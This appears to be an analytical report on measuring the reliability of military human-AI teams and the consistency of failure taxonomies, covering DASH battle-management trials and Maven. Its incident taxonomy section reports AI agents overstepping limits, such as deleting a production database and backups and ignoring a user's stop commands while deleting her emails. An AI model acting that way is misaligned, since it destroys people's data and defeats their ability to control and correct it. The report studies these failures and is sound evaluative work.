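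The Analysis Center has separate tools that use test data to measure reliability. Goldman describes models for "reliability growth", the improvement in a system's reliability as engineers find and fix its failure modes. The quantities that managers need for planning include the share of the initial failure rate that they will try to fix and the fraction by which each fix reduces the failures it addresses.

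For example, suppose a drone-video team fails ten times in 1,000 hours of testing, or once every 100 hours on average. The developer tries to fix the modes that cause 90% of these failures, and each fix is 70% effective. The expected rate is then:

10 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) = 3.7 failures per 1,000 hours, or one about every 270 hours.

If the failure rate is constant, the chance of completing a ten-hour mission rises from about 90% to 96%. Testers can check this prediction by running the improved system for another 1,000 hours. They can't check a risk score of 14 this way, because it doesn't predict a number of failures.

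The growth models could cover teaming failures too. A new training course would count as a fix, and its effectiveness would be the fraction by which it reduces the errors it targets. The planning models also assume that reliability drops between developmental and operational testing. If engineers operate the system in the earlier tests and soldiers in the later ones, some of that drop may come from teaming failures.

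Testers first have to agree on what counts as a failure, so Army programmes write failure definition and scoring criteria, as Werner, Schumeg and colleagues explain in *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models*. Evaluators use these criteria to sort test incidents into system aborts, essential function failures and non-essential function failures. An incident counts as a reliability failure if it affects the system's ability to complete its functions or its mission.

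Under that definition, an analyst's acceptance of a wrong label should count as a failure if it ruins the mission. But a programme could write criteria that count only equipment and software failures, which would overstate the team's reliability. At Programme A's 9.25% error rate, the team would make about 93 errors in 1,000 labels. The model makes 50 errors and the analysts catch five, so 45 of the team's errors are wrong labels that analysts accepted. The other 48 are correct labels that analysts rejected, and criteria that ignored wrong rejections would leave them out.

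### Measuring data and models directly

Werner and colleagues also describe measures that need less testing than a full reliability estimate but give an assessor more information than a rating of practices. For example, an evaluator could measure the quality of the data rather than ask whether the developer has a process for checking it. The paper gives six measures on a scale from 0 to 1, including completeness, uniqueness and how far the labels differ from the true values. Engineers can also deliberately degrade the data to see how the model's performance changes.

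For models, one measure is the smallest change to an input that would alter the model's answer. If very small changes are enough, the model isn't robust. The research team also searched for situations in which a model would behave unsafely. In a driving simulation where a neural network controlled a car following another car, the search found manoeuvres by the lead car that made the follower crash into it or leave the road.

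A "safety score" adjusts ordinary accuracy by weighting each kind of right or wrong answer according to its consequences. For Programme A, failing to label a missile launcher would probably do more harm than labelling a truck as one, although the reverse could be true if a label led directly to a strike. Basing the weights on the military safety standard or the programme's own failure criteria could leave less to individual judgement.

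These measures could reveal a weak model even when the engineering programme is well run. None of them includes an operator, so Programme A would do well on all of them. An evaluator could extend the safety score by recording the analyst's final answer instead of the model's label, but this would require a trial with analysts.

The Army has been trying to move from processes to measurements for several years. Hilburn (2021), then acting head of the Armaments Center's quality and reliability specialists, closed a briefing with next steps that included defining suitable processes, certifying data and arriving at measures. In January 2026 the Army hired a company to develop software that can identify and analyse "unpredictable" AI behaviour (DefenseScoop, 2026). In August, Pfaff (2026) argued in *From Reliability to Fit* that the military should shift its attention from the reliability of models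 to their "cognitive fit" within human-machine teams. Fit would be the right thing to examine for Programme A, but an assessor would need a way to measure it before using it in a release decision.

### Whether earlier scores predicted test results

The Army has used scorecards since about 2010, which should be long enough to find out whether programmes with good scores do better in tests. Pohland and Bernreuther report no such comparison. Goldman doesn't mention one for the 2024 scorecard, and there seems to be no public comparison for the AI scorecard either. A developer who tests with realistic data will probably find more failures before soldiers do, but it is unknown how much a difference of 10 or 20 points matters.

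A comparison would have to use scores that raters recorded before the tests began. Shepler and Welliver recommend adding early test results to the scorecard as they arrive. This makes sense for managing a programme, but a score that already included some of the test results would seem to predict reliability better than it did.

The number of programmes would also limit what the comparison could show. With 20 programmes, the correlation between scores and test results would have to be at least about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The Army would need to compare programmes of similar difficulty, since a simple radio with a poor score may well be more reliable than a complex missile system with a good one.

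Even a useful scorecard might show a weak correlation between early scores and test results. If raters flag a gap and the developer closes it before the test, the programme will have a bad early score and a good test result. Assessors could allow for this by recording which flagged gaps the developer closed, then comparing how often the related failures occurred where the gap was closed and where it stayed open. For Programme A's training course, they would compare the share of wrong labels that analysts accepted before and after the course included examples of wrong labels.

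## Testing whether two people classify the same failure alike

An assessor can count how often analysts accept wrong labels only after someone decides which incidents belong in that category. If two reviewers read reports of the same 40 incidents, and one finds 12 cases of overreliance while the other finds five, a programme's training plan could depend on who did the review. Researchers can test for this problem by asking people to classify the same incidents separately and comparing the results.

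Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) studied failures between people and AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions towards a user's goal, such as editing files or buying goods. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, they sorted 695 incidents into 12 failure modes and measured how well two coders agreed on each mode.

### Twelve failure modes from 695 incidents

The incidents come from two public collections, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database, which link to press reports. Together they held 3,754 records in June 2026. Wang and colleagues searched them by product name, tag and title, removed duplicates, and checked the remaining 950 against their sources. They rejected 255 because no real agent was involved, the agent hadn't caused a failure or harm, or the harm hadn't arisen between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

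Two of the researchers then described what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped similar descriptions into categories. They revised the categories over more than 16 rounds, splitting a category if its incidents differed in what the users could have done. Once the definitions were stable, both researchers classified 139 incidents independently. They settled their disagreements by discussion and divided the other 556 incidents between them.

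The last column of the table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect.

| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or what its role is | 88 | 0.93 |
| During interaction | Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 0.92 |
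| During interaction | Limited visibility | Users can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 38 | 0.85 |
| During interaction | Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 0.85 |
| During interaction | Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 261 | 0.89 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 0.80 |
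| When wrong | No timely intervention | People can see the failure but have no real chance to stop it | 60 | 0.91 |
| When wrong | Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop the agent or take over, and fails | 42 | 0.91 |
| When wrong | No effective repair | The people affected can't undo or correct the outcome | 42 | 0.79 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent's behaviour moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 0.74 |
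| Over time | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 0.89 |
| Over time | Unhealthy dependency | Users rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they used to manage themselves | 54 | 0.81 |

An incident can belong to several categories, so the counts add up to 1,142.

Some neighbouring categories are easy to confuse. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, so nobody had time to intervene. In another, an agent began deleting a woman's emails, and the repeated stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect, which makes this an intervention failure.

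### Cohen's kappa

Two coders will agree on some incidents by chance, particularly if a category is rare and both usually leave it blank. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two coders check 100 incidents for overreliance. Each finds it in 20 incidents, and they agree on 90:

| | Second coder: present | Second coder: absent | Total |
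|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: present | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| First coder: absent | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If each coder had picked 20 incidents at random, they would, on average, agree that overreliance was present in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of incidents and absent in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.69.

Kappa can be much lower with the same 90% agreement. If each coder had found overreliance in only five of the 100 incidents and they had still agreed on 90, they would never have picked the same incident. Kappa would then be about −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

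Kappa has no natural threshold for good agreement. *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization*, a study of errors behind surgical deaths, labels a value of 0.69 "moderate". *HFACS with an additional level of granularity* (O'Connor, 2008), a test of a military accident catalogue, follows a widely used guideline that classes anything above about 0.6 as substantial.

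### What the agreement figures can support

All 12 of Wang and colleagues' categories pass O'Connor's threshold. The lowest scores are for behavioural drift (0.74), lack of effective repair (0.79) and undetected failure (0.80), probably because coders have to infer more to apply these categories. A failed stop command is a visible event, but to classify an error as undetected, a coder has to work out who knew about it and when, which a press report may not include.

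The differences in agreement between categories may also be partly due to chance. If drift was as common in the 139 shared incidents as in the whole collection, it would appear in about 11 of them. If both coders found drift in eight incidents and only one coder found it in another five, kappa would be 0.74. If both had found drift in one of those five, kappa would be 0.80. Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but on these assumptions a rough 95% interval for drift runs from about 0.5 to 0.95.

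A more serious limit is that the two coders had helped write the definitions and had discussed them over more than 16 rounds. The paper doesn't report whether the 139 shared incidents were separate from the 200 used to build the categories. If the coders drew the 139 at random from all 695, they would have already seen about 40. The figures therefore show that people who know the catalogue well can apply it consistently. A reviewer at an Army test command with an afternoon's training might do much worse.

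Agreement can also change with new cases. When the surgical researchers improved their tool and applied it to 430 more deaths, kappa rose for five of their six measures but fell from 0.89 to 0.79 for situational awareness.

### Six risk clusters from the literature

Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, built their taxonomy from published research instead of incidents. It has six "risk clusters":

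- trust miscalibration, which covers both overreliance and underreliance
- cognitive burden, such as the work of checking AI output
- an accountability gap, in which nobody is sure who is responsible for a decision
- capability erosion, or the loss of skill through long use of AI
- goal misalignment between the AI's objective and human values or professional norms
- AI anxiety and technostress, the strain of adapting to AI and fearing replacement by it

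The taxonomy covers four stages of collaboration (task allocation, interaction, feedback and adoption) and includes the hypothesis that risks cascade from one cluster to another. For example, an analyst who has too much AI output to check may start accepting it unread. Stressed workers may hand more tasks to the AI, which makes them more dependent on it and erodes their skills.

Ahmed and colleagues cite studies of the individual risks and of some links between them, including reviews of how detailed explanations can overload people and encourage automation bias. But they acknowledge that the strength and direction of the proposed relationships remain largely untested. The direction matters when choosing a remedy, because heavy workload may cause overreliance, but a headquarters that sees a crew relying on its software may also give that crew more work. Researchers could test whether workload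 causes overreliance by varying the number of tracks a crew watches and counting the wrong labels it accepts, but testing the loss of skill would take months.

The taxonomy cites little evidence on defence. Its table lists nine works for defence and other high-stakes public services, and one article on the ethics of AI-enabled warfare supports three of the six clusters. The paper describes no systematic literature search and no check that two readers would sort the literature into the same clusters. The clusters would also be hard to apply to incidents because they overlap. For example, if an overloaded analyst approves a wrong label when nobody has settled who is responsible, the incident fits three of them.

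### Agreement on a military catalogue of human error

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether people agree when they classify failures using a military catalogue of human-AI teaming failures. The closest evidence concerns the Defense Department's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DOD-HFACS), which investigators use to record the human causes of accidents. The version O'Connor tested had 147 codes.

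O'Connor's raters were 123 naval aviators training as safety officers. After two hours of practice with the system, each coded one of two real accidents. They mostly agreed on which codes didn't apply, which was often easy to tell. If weather had clearly played no part, for example, they could dismiss all the weather codes at once. They agreed much less on the causes. Across the two accidents, at least half the raters chose a given code in 17 instances, none of which reached O'Connor's threshold.

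The 0.6 threshold was strict for codes that raters selected. O'Connor compared the raters' agreement with what coin tosses would produce, rather than using Cohen's kappa, and on this measure a code reaches 0.6 only if about 89% of raters make the same choice. "Command oversight inadequate", which 88% chose for one accident, fell just short. But the aviators also did poorly against two experts, matching them significantly more often than chance on only six of the 21 codes the experts chose for one accident and nine of the 26 for the other.

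O'Connor's main explanation was overlapping definitions. "Complacency" and "overconfidence" were separate codes, for example, but the definition of complacency included "an attitude of overconfidence".

Two later studies had similar results. In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system* (2010), O'Connor, Walliser and Philips asked 22 military officers to code an incident from an interview. The average multi-rater kappa was 0.75, but at least half the officers agreed on only 22.5% of the codes selected. In *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2011), O'Connor and Walker put 204 students into 30 simulated investigation boards, which is closer to how the military investigates accidents. The equivalent figure was 14.6%. An average across all the codes can be high mainly because raters agree on which codes don't apply.

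O'Connor led all three studies, but the Defense Department also tried to fix the problem. It reduced the 147 codes to 109 and added a checklist, as King (2015) describes in *A Comprehensive Effort to Arrive at an Optimally Reliable Human Factors Taxonomy*. Kappa was 0.85 at the broadest level of the system, where agreement is easiest, and King thought more work was needed.

Under the Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) Handbook Version 8.0*, investigators establish the causes of an accident and answer a set of questions before they look at the codes. They should also be willing to drop contentious codes. Dropping these codes may make the records more consistent, but it could also remove teaming failures, which can often be classified in more than one way.

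Revising a catalogue also makes it harder to follow trends. According to Air Force Reserve Command's *Department of the Air Force transition to DoD HFACS 8.0 early April*, the codes in version 8.0 don't match those in 7.0, so users have to search the two sets of records separately. The Army could have the same problem with its "living" list of AI failure modes.

### Four tests for a catalogue

O'Connor judged DOD-HFACS by whether it was logical and economical, did what its designers intended, and was useful. These criteria suggest four practical tests for a catalogue of teaming failures.

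| Test | How to run it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Clear definitions | Give new users similar cases and only the written definitions | Users need the authors to explain where one category ends |
| Agreement between users | Ask the intended users to code the same incidents separately | The average is high, but users disagree about the categories they select |
| Coverage of new cases | Code incidents from a source that played no part in building the catalogue | Many cases fit badly or not at all |
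| Usefulness for choosing a mitigation | Ask engineers to propose remedies with and without the catalogue | The remedies are no better with it |

The agreement test should start with the raw evidence. *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* reports a kappa of 0.70 for sorting the root causes of hospital incidents into main categories, but only 0.45 for the number of root causes per incident. A test that gave every coder the same list of causes would miss disagreement about how many causes there were.

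Wang and colleagues' rule for splitting categories should help designers choose mitigations. A stop button would have been useless against an agent that deleted a database in nine seconds, but an approval step or narrower permissions could have prevented the deletion. The woman whose emails were disappearing needed a stop command that worked from her phone. However, the paper reports no trial in which designers used the catalogue to choose mitigations.

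A catalogue can also be combined with a list of possible remedies. *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management* describes a matrix that matches each DOD-HFACS-style failure category with five kinds of intervention: organisation, crew, technology, task and environment. Its users then rate each option on criteria such as cost, feasibility and likely effectiveness. For drone-video analysts who accept wrong labels, the options might include more staff, a better course, a clearer display, a slower pace or a quieter room. The matrix makes it harder to choose retraining without considering alternatives, but the ratings still depend on the users' judgement.

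### Why high agreement doesn't show completeness

Two coders can agree perfectly while using a catalogue that lacks an important category. They may both put failures of that kind in the same wrong category, or both leave them out. Even a catalogue derived from a single accident could have a high kappa if its few categories were clear.

Wang and colleagues checked for missing failure modes by sampling 280 of the 2,775 records that their search hadn't retrieved. They found 23 relevant incidents, all of which fitted the existing modes, and concluded that the taxonomy was saturated. But with only 23 cases, up to 12% of the missed incidents could still need a new mode, at 95% confidence. The sample suggests that the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, so as many as 28 might not fit.

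Both samples also came from the same two repositories under the same inclusion rules. None of the 12 modes covers disuse, and the rules would have excluded most cases of it. If a guard ignores a correct AI warning and an intruder gets in, the AI hasn't caused the failure, so the case doesn't qualify. The researchers could apply these rules to every remaining record without discovering that the category was missing.

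Public reporting introduces another bias. Wang and colleagues warn that their collection may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, while failures that organisations catch internally, or that nobody notices, rarely appear. They therefore don't treat their counts as estimates of how common each failure is. Suppose people wrongly accept an AI's output 1,000 times and wrongly reject it 1,000 times. If journalists report one in 50 of the first kind and one in 1,000 of the second, a repository of their reports will contain 20 cases of overreliance and one of disuse.

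### What transfers to military use

The testing method should transfer to military catalogues more easily than the 12 categories. Limited visibility, late intervention and failed handoffs matter a great deal to a missile crew, but chatbots that pose as therapists matter little. Crews also have drills and a chain of command that ordinary users lack. These may prevent some failures and cause others, such as several crews reinforcing one another's mistake, and the taxonomy has no specific category for that failure.

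All 12 failure modes appeared both when people took part at each step and when the agent worked largely alone. A military programme therefore can't rule out any of them just by keeping a person involved, though doing so may change how much damage they do.

Researchers can test whether people classify military incidents alike, even though secrecy makes those incidents hard to study through public repositories. O'Connor used real Navy accidents and published the statistics without describing what happened. But without those descriptions, outsiders can't judge whether the cases were unusually easy or hard to classify.

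Military investigators may have better evidence than journalists, including system logs and crew interviews. They could also record details that Wang and colleagues found missing from the public repositories: the agent's level of autonomy, the number of actions between the last human input and the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the outcome, and who was harmed.

A military study would probably have few incidents, so a single disagreement could change kappa considerably. Suppose two people use a catalogue to code 30 incidents, and the first finds mode confusion in three of them. Kappa for that category is 0.78 if the second coder finds it in only two of those three, and 0.47 if the second finds it in only one. Exercises could supply more cases, including some in which a crew ignored correct advice. The coders should be the safety officers and testers who will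 use the catalogue, with the training they would normally receive.

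## Trials with military crews before fielding

Once testers agree on what counts as overreliance, they can give operators some wrong AI outputs and count how many they accept. In May 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO 2024) announced four frameworks for testing AI systems. One of them, dated April 2024, gives guidance on testing human-systems integration, which means fitting a system to the people who use it. The others cover the AI model, its integration with other systems, and operational testing.

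### What testers should measure

The human-systems framework covers workload, trust, situational awareness and team performance. Overreliance can make some of these measures look better. A drone-video analyst who confirms every label without looking at the picture will probably report low workload and high trust. Testers might find the problem by pausing the exercise and asking the analyst which vehicle is on the screen. Team performance would reveal it only if the AI made mistakes during the trial, and a good model may make very few.

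Testers also need to know who makes the decisions. In *Integrating Human-AI Teaming into Modeling and Simulation*, Holland, Whitaker and colleagues (2025) use "human-machine teaming" for teams in which the machine mainly supports the person, and "human-AI teaming" for those in which the two share decisions as near-peers. An acceptance rate suits the first kind of team, where a person approves each output. For the second kind, testers would also have to count the bad decisions the AI made without asking anyone.

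Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that testers have concentrated on how well the technical product performs rather than on how operators and the product work together. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), calls tests of human-machine teaming and calibrated trust critical for avoiding costly rework.

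### Whether the guidance is still in force

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have withdrawn the 2024 framework, but its standing is uncertain. The office that issued it has changed twice, though neither change cancels the office's earlier guidance. In August 2025 the deputy secretary of defense put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of the office (Congressional Research Service, *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025)). In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office (Soldier Systems Daily, *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026)).

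The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January may matter more. It redirected the office towards speeding up AI projects, starting with seven priorities. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains that the strategy treats test and evaluation as a possible "blocker" to fielding. A board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by statute. A programme could presumably ask it to waive a trial with operators to save time. But the strategy also calls for continuous field experiments with feedback within days, which could give testers more chances to watch crews use AI.

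### Turning overreliance into a test

The scorecard example included the failure mode "operator accepts a wrong label after many right ones". To test for it, a programme has to decide what to count, which errors to plant, what to compare the result with and what result is good enough. The figures below are invented.

Testers count a failure when an analyst confirms a label that the testers know is wrong, provided that the picture shows the mistake and the analyst has at least ten seconds to look. Without the last two conditions, the count would include mistakes that no analyst could have caught.

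Each of 20 analysts sees 200 labelled vehicles. Testers plant wrong labels on ten of them, which matches the model's normal error rate of 5%. The wrong labels come from mistakes the model made in earlier tests, because invented errors may be too easy to spot. Most appear after a long run of correct labels, because the failure mode being tested depends on such a run. The analysts know that the software can be wrong, as they would in service, but not that testers have chosen the errors.

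As a control, the same analysts also classify vehicles in comparable video without AI labels. Half of them start with the AI and half without it, so that practice and fatigue don't favour either condition. The vehicles that the model mislabels appear in both sets, but no analyst sees the same clip twice. Comparing the two conditions lets the testers separate overreliance from the ordinary difficulty of the task. If analysts accept 25% of the wrong labels but make the same mistakes 10% of the time without labels, the AI accounts for about 15 percentage points of the error rate.

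**The pass criterion.** The programme sets this before the trial. Suppose the mission allows the team to get at most 2.5% of labels wrong, and analysts reject 1% of right labels. By the formula for team error, they can accept at most 31% of wrong ones:

0.05 × 0.31 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.025.

In the trial, the analysts accept 50 of the 200 wrong labels (25%) and reject 38 of the 3,800 right ones. The team's error rate is therefore 2.2%, less than half the model's 5%. The true rate at which analysts accept wrong labels could be higher than 25%, but if all 200 answers are independent, testers can be 95% confident that it is no more than about 30%, so the programme just passes.

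The answers probably aren't independent, because some analysts are more trusting than others. If the 200 answers contain only as much information as 70 independent ones, the upper limit rises to about a third and the programme fails. Showing the same analysts twice as many wrong labels would hardly lower the limit, but testing 60 analysts would lower it to about 30% if the result were still 25%.

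Passing the trial wouldn't necessarily make the AI worth having. If analysts without the AI mislabelled only 2% of vehicles, adopting it would make the unit slightly less accurate. The programme might still want the AI to save time, but should then measure the time saved.

If the programme fails, the developer might add an explanation of each label. James Ryseff, an analyst at the research institute RAND, warns against relying on explanations. In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (2024), he reports that experiments have repeatedly found that they make people more likely to defer to an AI without making the team more accurate. One reason he gives is that an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer, which doesn't help a person who can't work out the right answer. A display that marks blurred or missing imagery might do better, since the analyst would know where to look.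 The developer could test this by repeating the trial with both displays and a fresh set of errors.

Planting errors is easiest in a simulator, where every crew can face the same situation and nobody fires a real weapon. Holland and colleagues say that evaluating human-AI teams is complex and often infeasible, and propose using the military's "live, virtual, constructive" simulations. In a live simulation, real people operate real equipment on a simulated mission. In a virtual one, real people operate simulated equipment, and in a constructive one, both the people and the equipment are simulated. Holland and colleagues would run the actual AI software in all three kinds, because a simplified imitation can't represent its true performance.

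A virtual simulation suits the overreliance trial well. A constructive simulation can't supply the acceptance rate, since a programmer would have to decide how often the simulated analysts accept wrong labels, but it could show how a measured rate would affect a longer mission.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

In the trial above, overreliance was common enough to count. Testers face a harder problem when a failure is rare and they see none. If a failure happens with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

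(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that is still possible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A crew that completes 100 trials without a failure could still fail in as many as 3% of engagements. One failure in the 100 trials would raise that upper limit to about 4.7%. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers need 299 trials if they see no failures and 473 if they see one. At an hour per engagement, even 299 trials would take almost 300 hours of crew time.

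The trials must also vary, because one crew repeating the same scenario 300 times might learn the answer after the first few.

Planting errors reduces the number of trials needed because testers don't have to wait for the AI to make a mistake. Suppose a model mislabels one vehicle in 1,000, a rate that developers can measure by running it on stored video without analysts. If analysts accept 25% of its wrong labels, the team will confirm a wrong label about once in 4,000 vehicles. Testers who waited for natural errors would need about 12,000 trials without a confirmed error to show a rate that low, whereas 200 planted errors give a reasonable estimate of the 25% acceptance rate.

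The shortcut probably makes the team look better than it is. Analysts who see a wrong label every few minutes have a reason to keep checking, but they may stop if they see only one a week. Testers can look for this effect by giving some analysts several long sessions with only one or two errors per session. These sessions would produce much less data per hour, but under conditions closer to service.

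### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The experiments tested AI tools for battle management, the work of deciding which forces to use against which targets. The tools produced "courses of action", or plans for achieving a commander's aim.

The third experiment, DASH 3, brought together operators from the United States, Canada and Britain with seven development teams, six from industry and one from the Air Force. The plans included long-range strikes, electronic warfare, space and cyber problems, and moving aircraft between bases, according to the Air Force release on DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service. For a bomber attack, a tool might compare several routes and work out the refuelling, surveillance and cyber support each needed.

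Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, said 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. The figure for people's plans was 48%. Ohlund also said the machines produced plans up to 90% faster than traditional methods, and that they took less than a minute. People typically took about 19 minutes, which would make the machines about 95% faster, so the two speed figures may cover different tasks.

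The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The published accounts don't name the judges, their criteria or the number of plans they scored. The scores would be less reliable if the judges knew which plans came from a machine, or if two judges would have rated the same plan differently. Air Force training doesn't typically cover the scenario used, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, so the operators might have done better on familiar work.

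### Unworkable plans in an earlier round

DASH 2 posed the narrower problem of choosing aircraft and weapons for given targets. Developers first watched crews work without AI and designed software around the crews' needs. Human-only teams then competed against human-machine teams, as TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes.

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the programme, said an algorithm produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three. But the algorithm's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* describes one that used infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. Claude described the errors as subtle rather than blatant (Breaking Defense, 2025). A hurried crew could easily approve such a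 plan, because the weapon and the target might both look right.

The official account was more favourable. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reported that the machines generated 30 times more options than the human-only teams. A fuller copy of the release, MilitarySpot's *Air Force using AI in complex battlespaces*, reported that the software was as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

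| Round | Machine speed | Human speed | Quality of the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | About seven times faster than people | Not given | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2 | About 8 seconds for ten plans | 16 minutes for three plans | On a par with people, but some plans not completely viable |
| DASH 3 | Under a minute | About 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best system; 48% for people |

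The two descriptions of DASH 2 can both be true. Software that makes as many mistakes as people may make different ones, so a crew that knows how to check a colleague's plan may not know where to look for errors in one generated by software.

### What the DASH figures leave out

The most important missing result is whether crews caught the machine's bad plans. If errors are independent and 97% of plans are viable, a set of ten has about a 26% chance of containing at least one bad plan. At 70% viability, the chance is about 97%. A bad plan does no harm if the crew notices and repairs it, or chooses another. The good plans in the set don't help if the crew chooses a bad one because it looks the most aggressive or uses the fewest aircraft.

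The speed figures leave out the time a crew needs to check the machine's plans. In DASH 2, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 plans for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A crew that spent one minute on each would need five hours to check the plans for a single problem. With only ten plans, a minute's checking per plan would change the comparison from eight seconds against 16 minutes to about ten minutes against 16. The Air Force could have reported how long the human-machine teams took to reach a decision, which is the figure a commander needs.

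DASH 3 also compares the best machine with typical human performance. Part of the best machine's lead may be luck. If seven equally good tools each produce viable plans 85% of the time, and judges score 30 plans from each, the top scorer will reach about 93% on average despite being no better than the others. A fairer comparison would use the average tool and the average crew, or test the winning tool again on new problems. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, but the figures don't show how a unit would do with one of the other tools.

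DASH 3 also offers little evidence that developers had fixed the kind of weather mistake seen in DASH 2. The simulation didn't fully include weather, so people added events such as airfield closures and delays by hand. Judges who weren't considering clouds might have rated a plan as viable even if its sensor was unsuited to cloudy conditions.

Ohlund's team monitored the AI's outputs and saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant outputs). By the rule of three, the strength of this result depends on how many outputs the team checked. The organisers also did the monitoring in this trial, whereas a unit in combat would have to rely on its own.

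Operators became more trusting as the experiment went on. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, said that some outputs were about "80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. This suggests she treated the plans as drafts, as a careful operator might. But the release doesn't report whether operators trusted the better tools more than the worse ones.

Future rounds could fill the main gap with few extra resources, because the organisers already have crews, tools and people to judge the plans. They could slip a plan with a known flaw into some sets, record which plan each crew chose and how long it took, and compare the results with those of crews planning without AI.

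### What a short trial may miss

Some problems develop only after a crew has used a system for months. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the US Army, points out that soldiers in the best small units become so close that they can recognise one another in the dark by outline and walk. Good staffs likewise learn their commander's style and needs over time. A crew that first uses an AI tool in a five-day trial has little chance to develop similar familiarity with it.

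Inexperience with the tool could bias a short trial in either direction. New users may miss errors that experienced users would recognise, but they may also check more carefully because the tool is unfamiliar. RAND says that lessons from civilian teams will need substantial adaptation to military settings, so an acceptance rate from students or doctors can't simply replace one from a missile crew.

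Ryseff argues that soldiers learn a machine's strengths and weaknesses best through repeated use in realistic conditions, and he would put prototypes into exercises early. He also wants the military to judge an AI by what it adds to the team. If soldiers find 70 of 100 hidden bombs, a model that finds 15 of the 30 they missed raises the total to 85. A model that finds 65 of the 70 they found adds nothing, although it would score higher in a test of the models alone.

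The Army has begun to run somewhat longer trials. In a study published in September 2026, 13 soldiers spent two weeks in a simulation, operating a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and shared drones against a human-controlled enemy. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) reports that the soldiers developed effective ways of coordinating and that their self-reported workload stayed stable as missions became more complex. These results are encouraging about soldiers' ability to manage this mix of vehicles, but a stable workload doesn't show that they were still checking the information they got from the machines.

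A programme could test for slower changes by repeating the planted-error trial with the same crew after several months of use. If the drone-video analysts accepted 40% of wrong labels in the second trial, up from 25% in the first, the team's error rate would rise from 2.2% to almost 3%, above the limit it had initially met. The Army plans to assess an autonomous minefield-breaching unit in early 2027 and, according to Military Times, wants to prioritise fielding systems that combine crewed and uncrewed vehicles by fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. That schedule would be tight, but a crew first tested in February could be tested again in August.

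## Language models in the Maven targeting system in 2026

A crew trial measures how people work with one version of an AI system, and its results may not apply after developers change the model. This problem became pressing in 2026, when US forces conducted an air campaign against Iran using a targeting system that contained a general-purpose language model. Weeks earlier, the Pentagon had set a goal of being able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release.

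The software company Palantir built the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it puts satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other intelligence on one map. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can select a target, compare the available ways to strike it by distance, fuel and time, and order the strike from the same screen. The language model lets users ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

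### What the language model did

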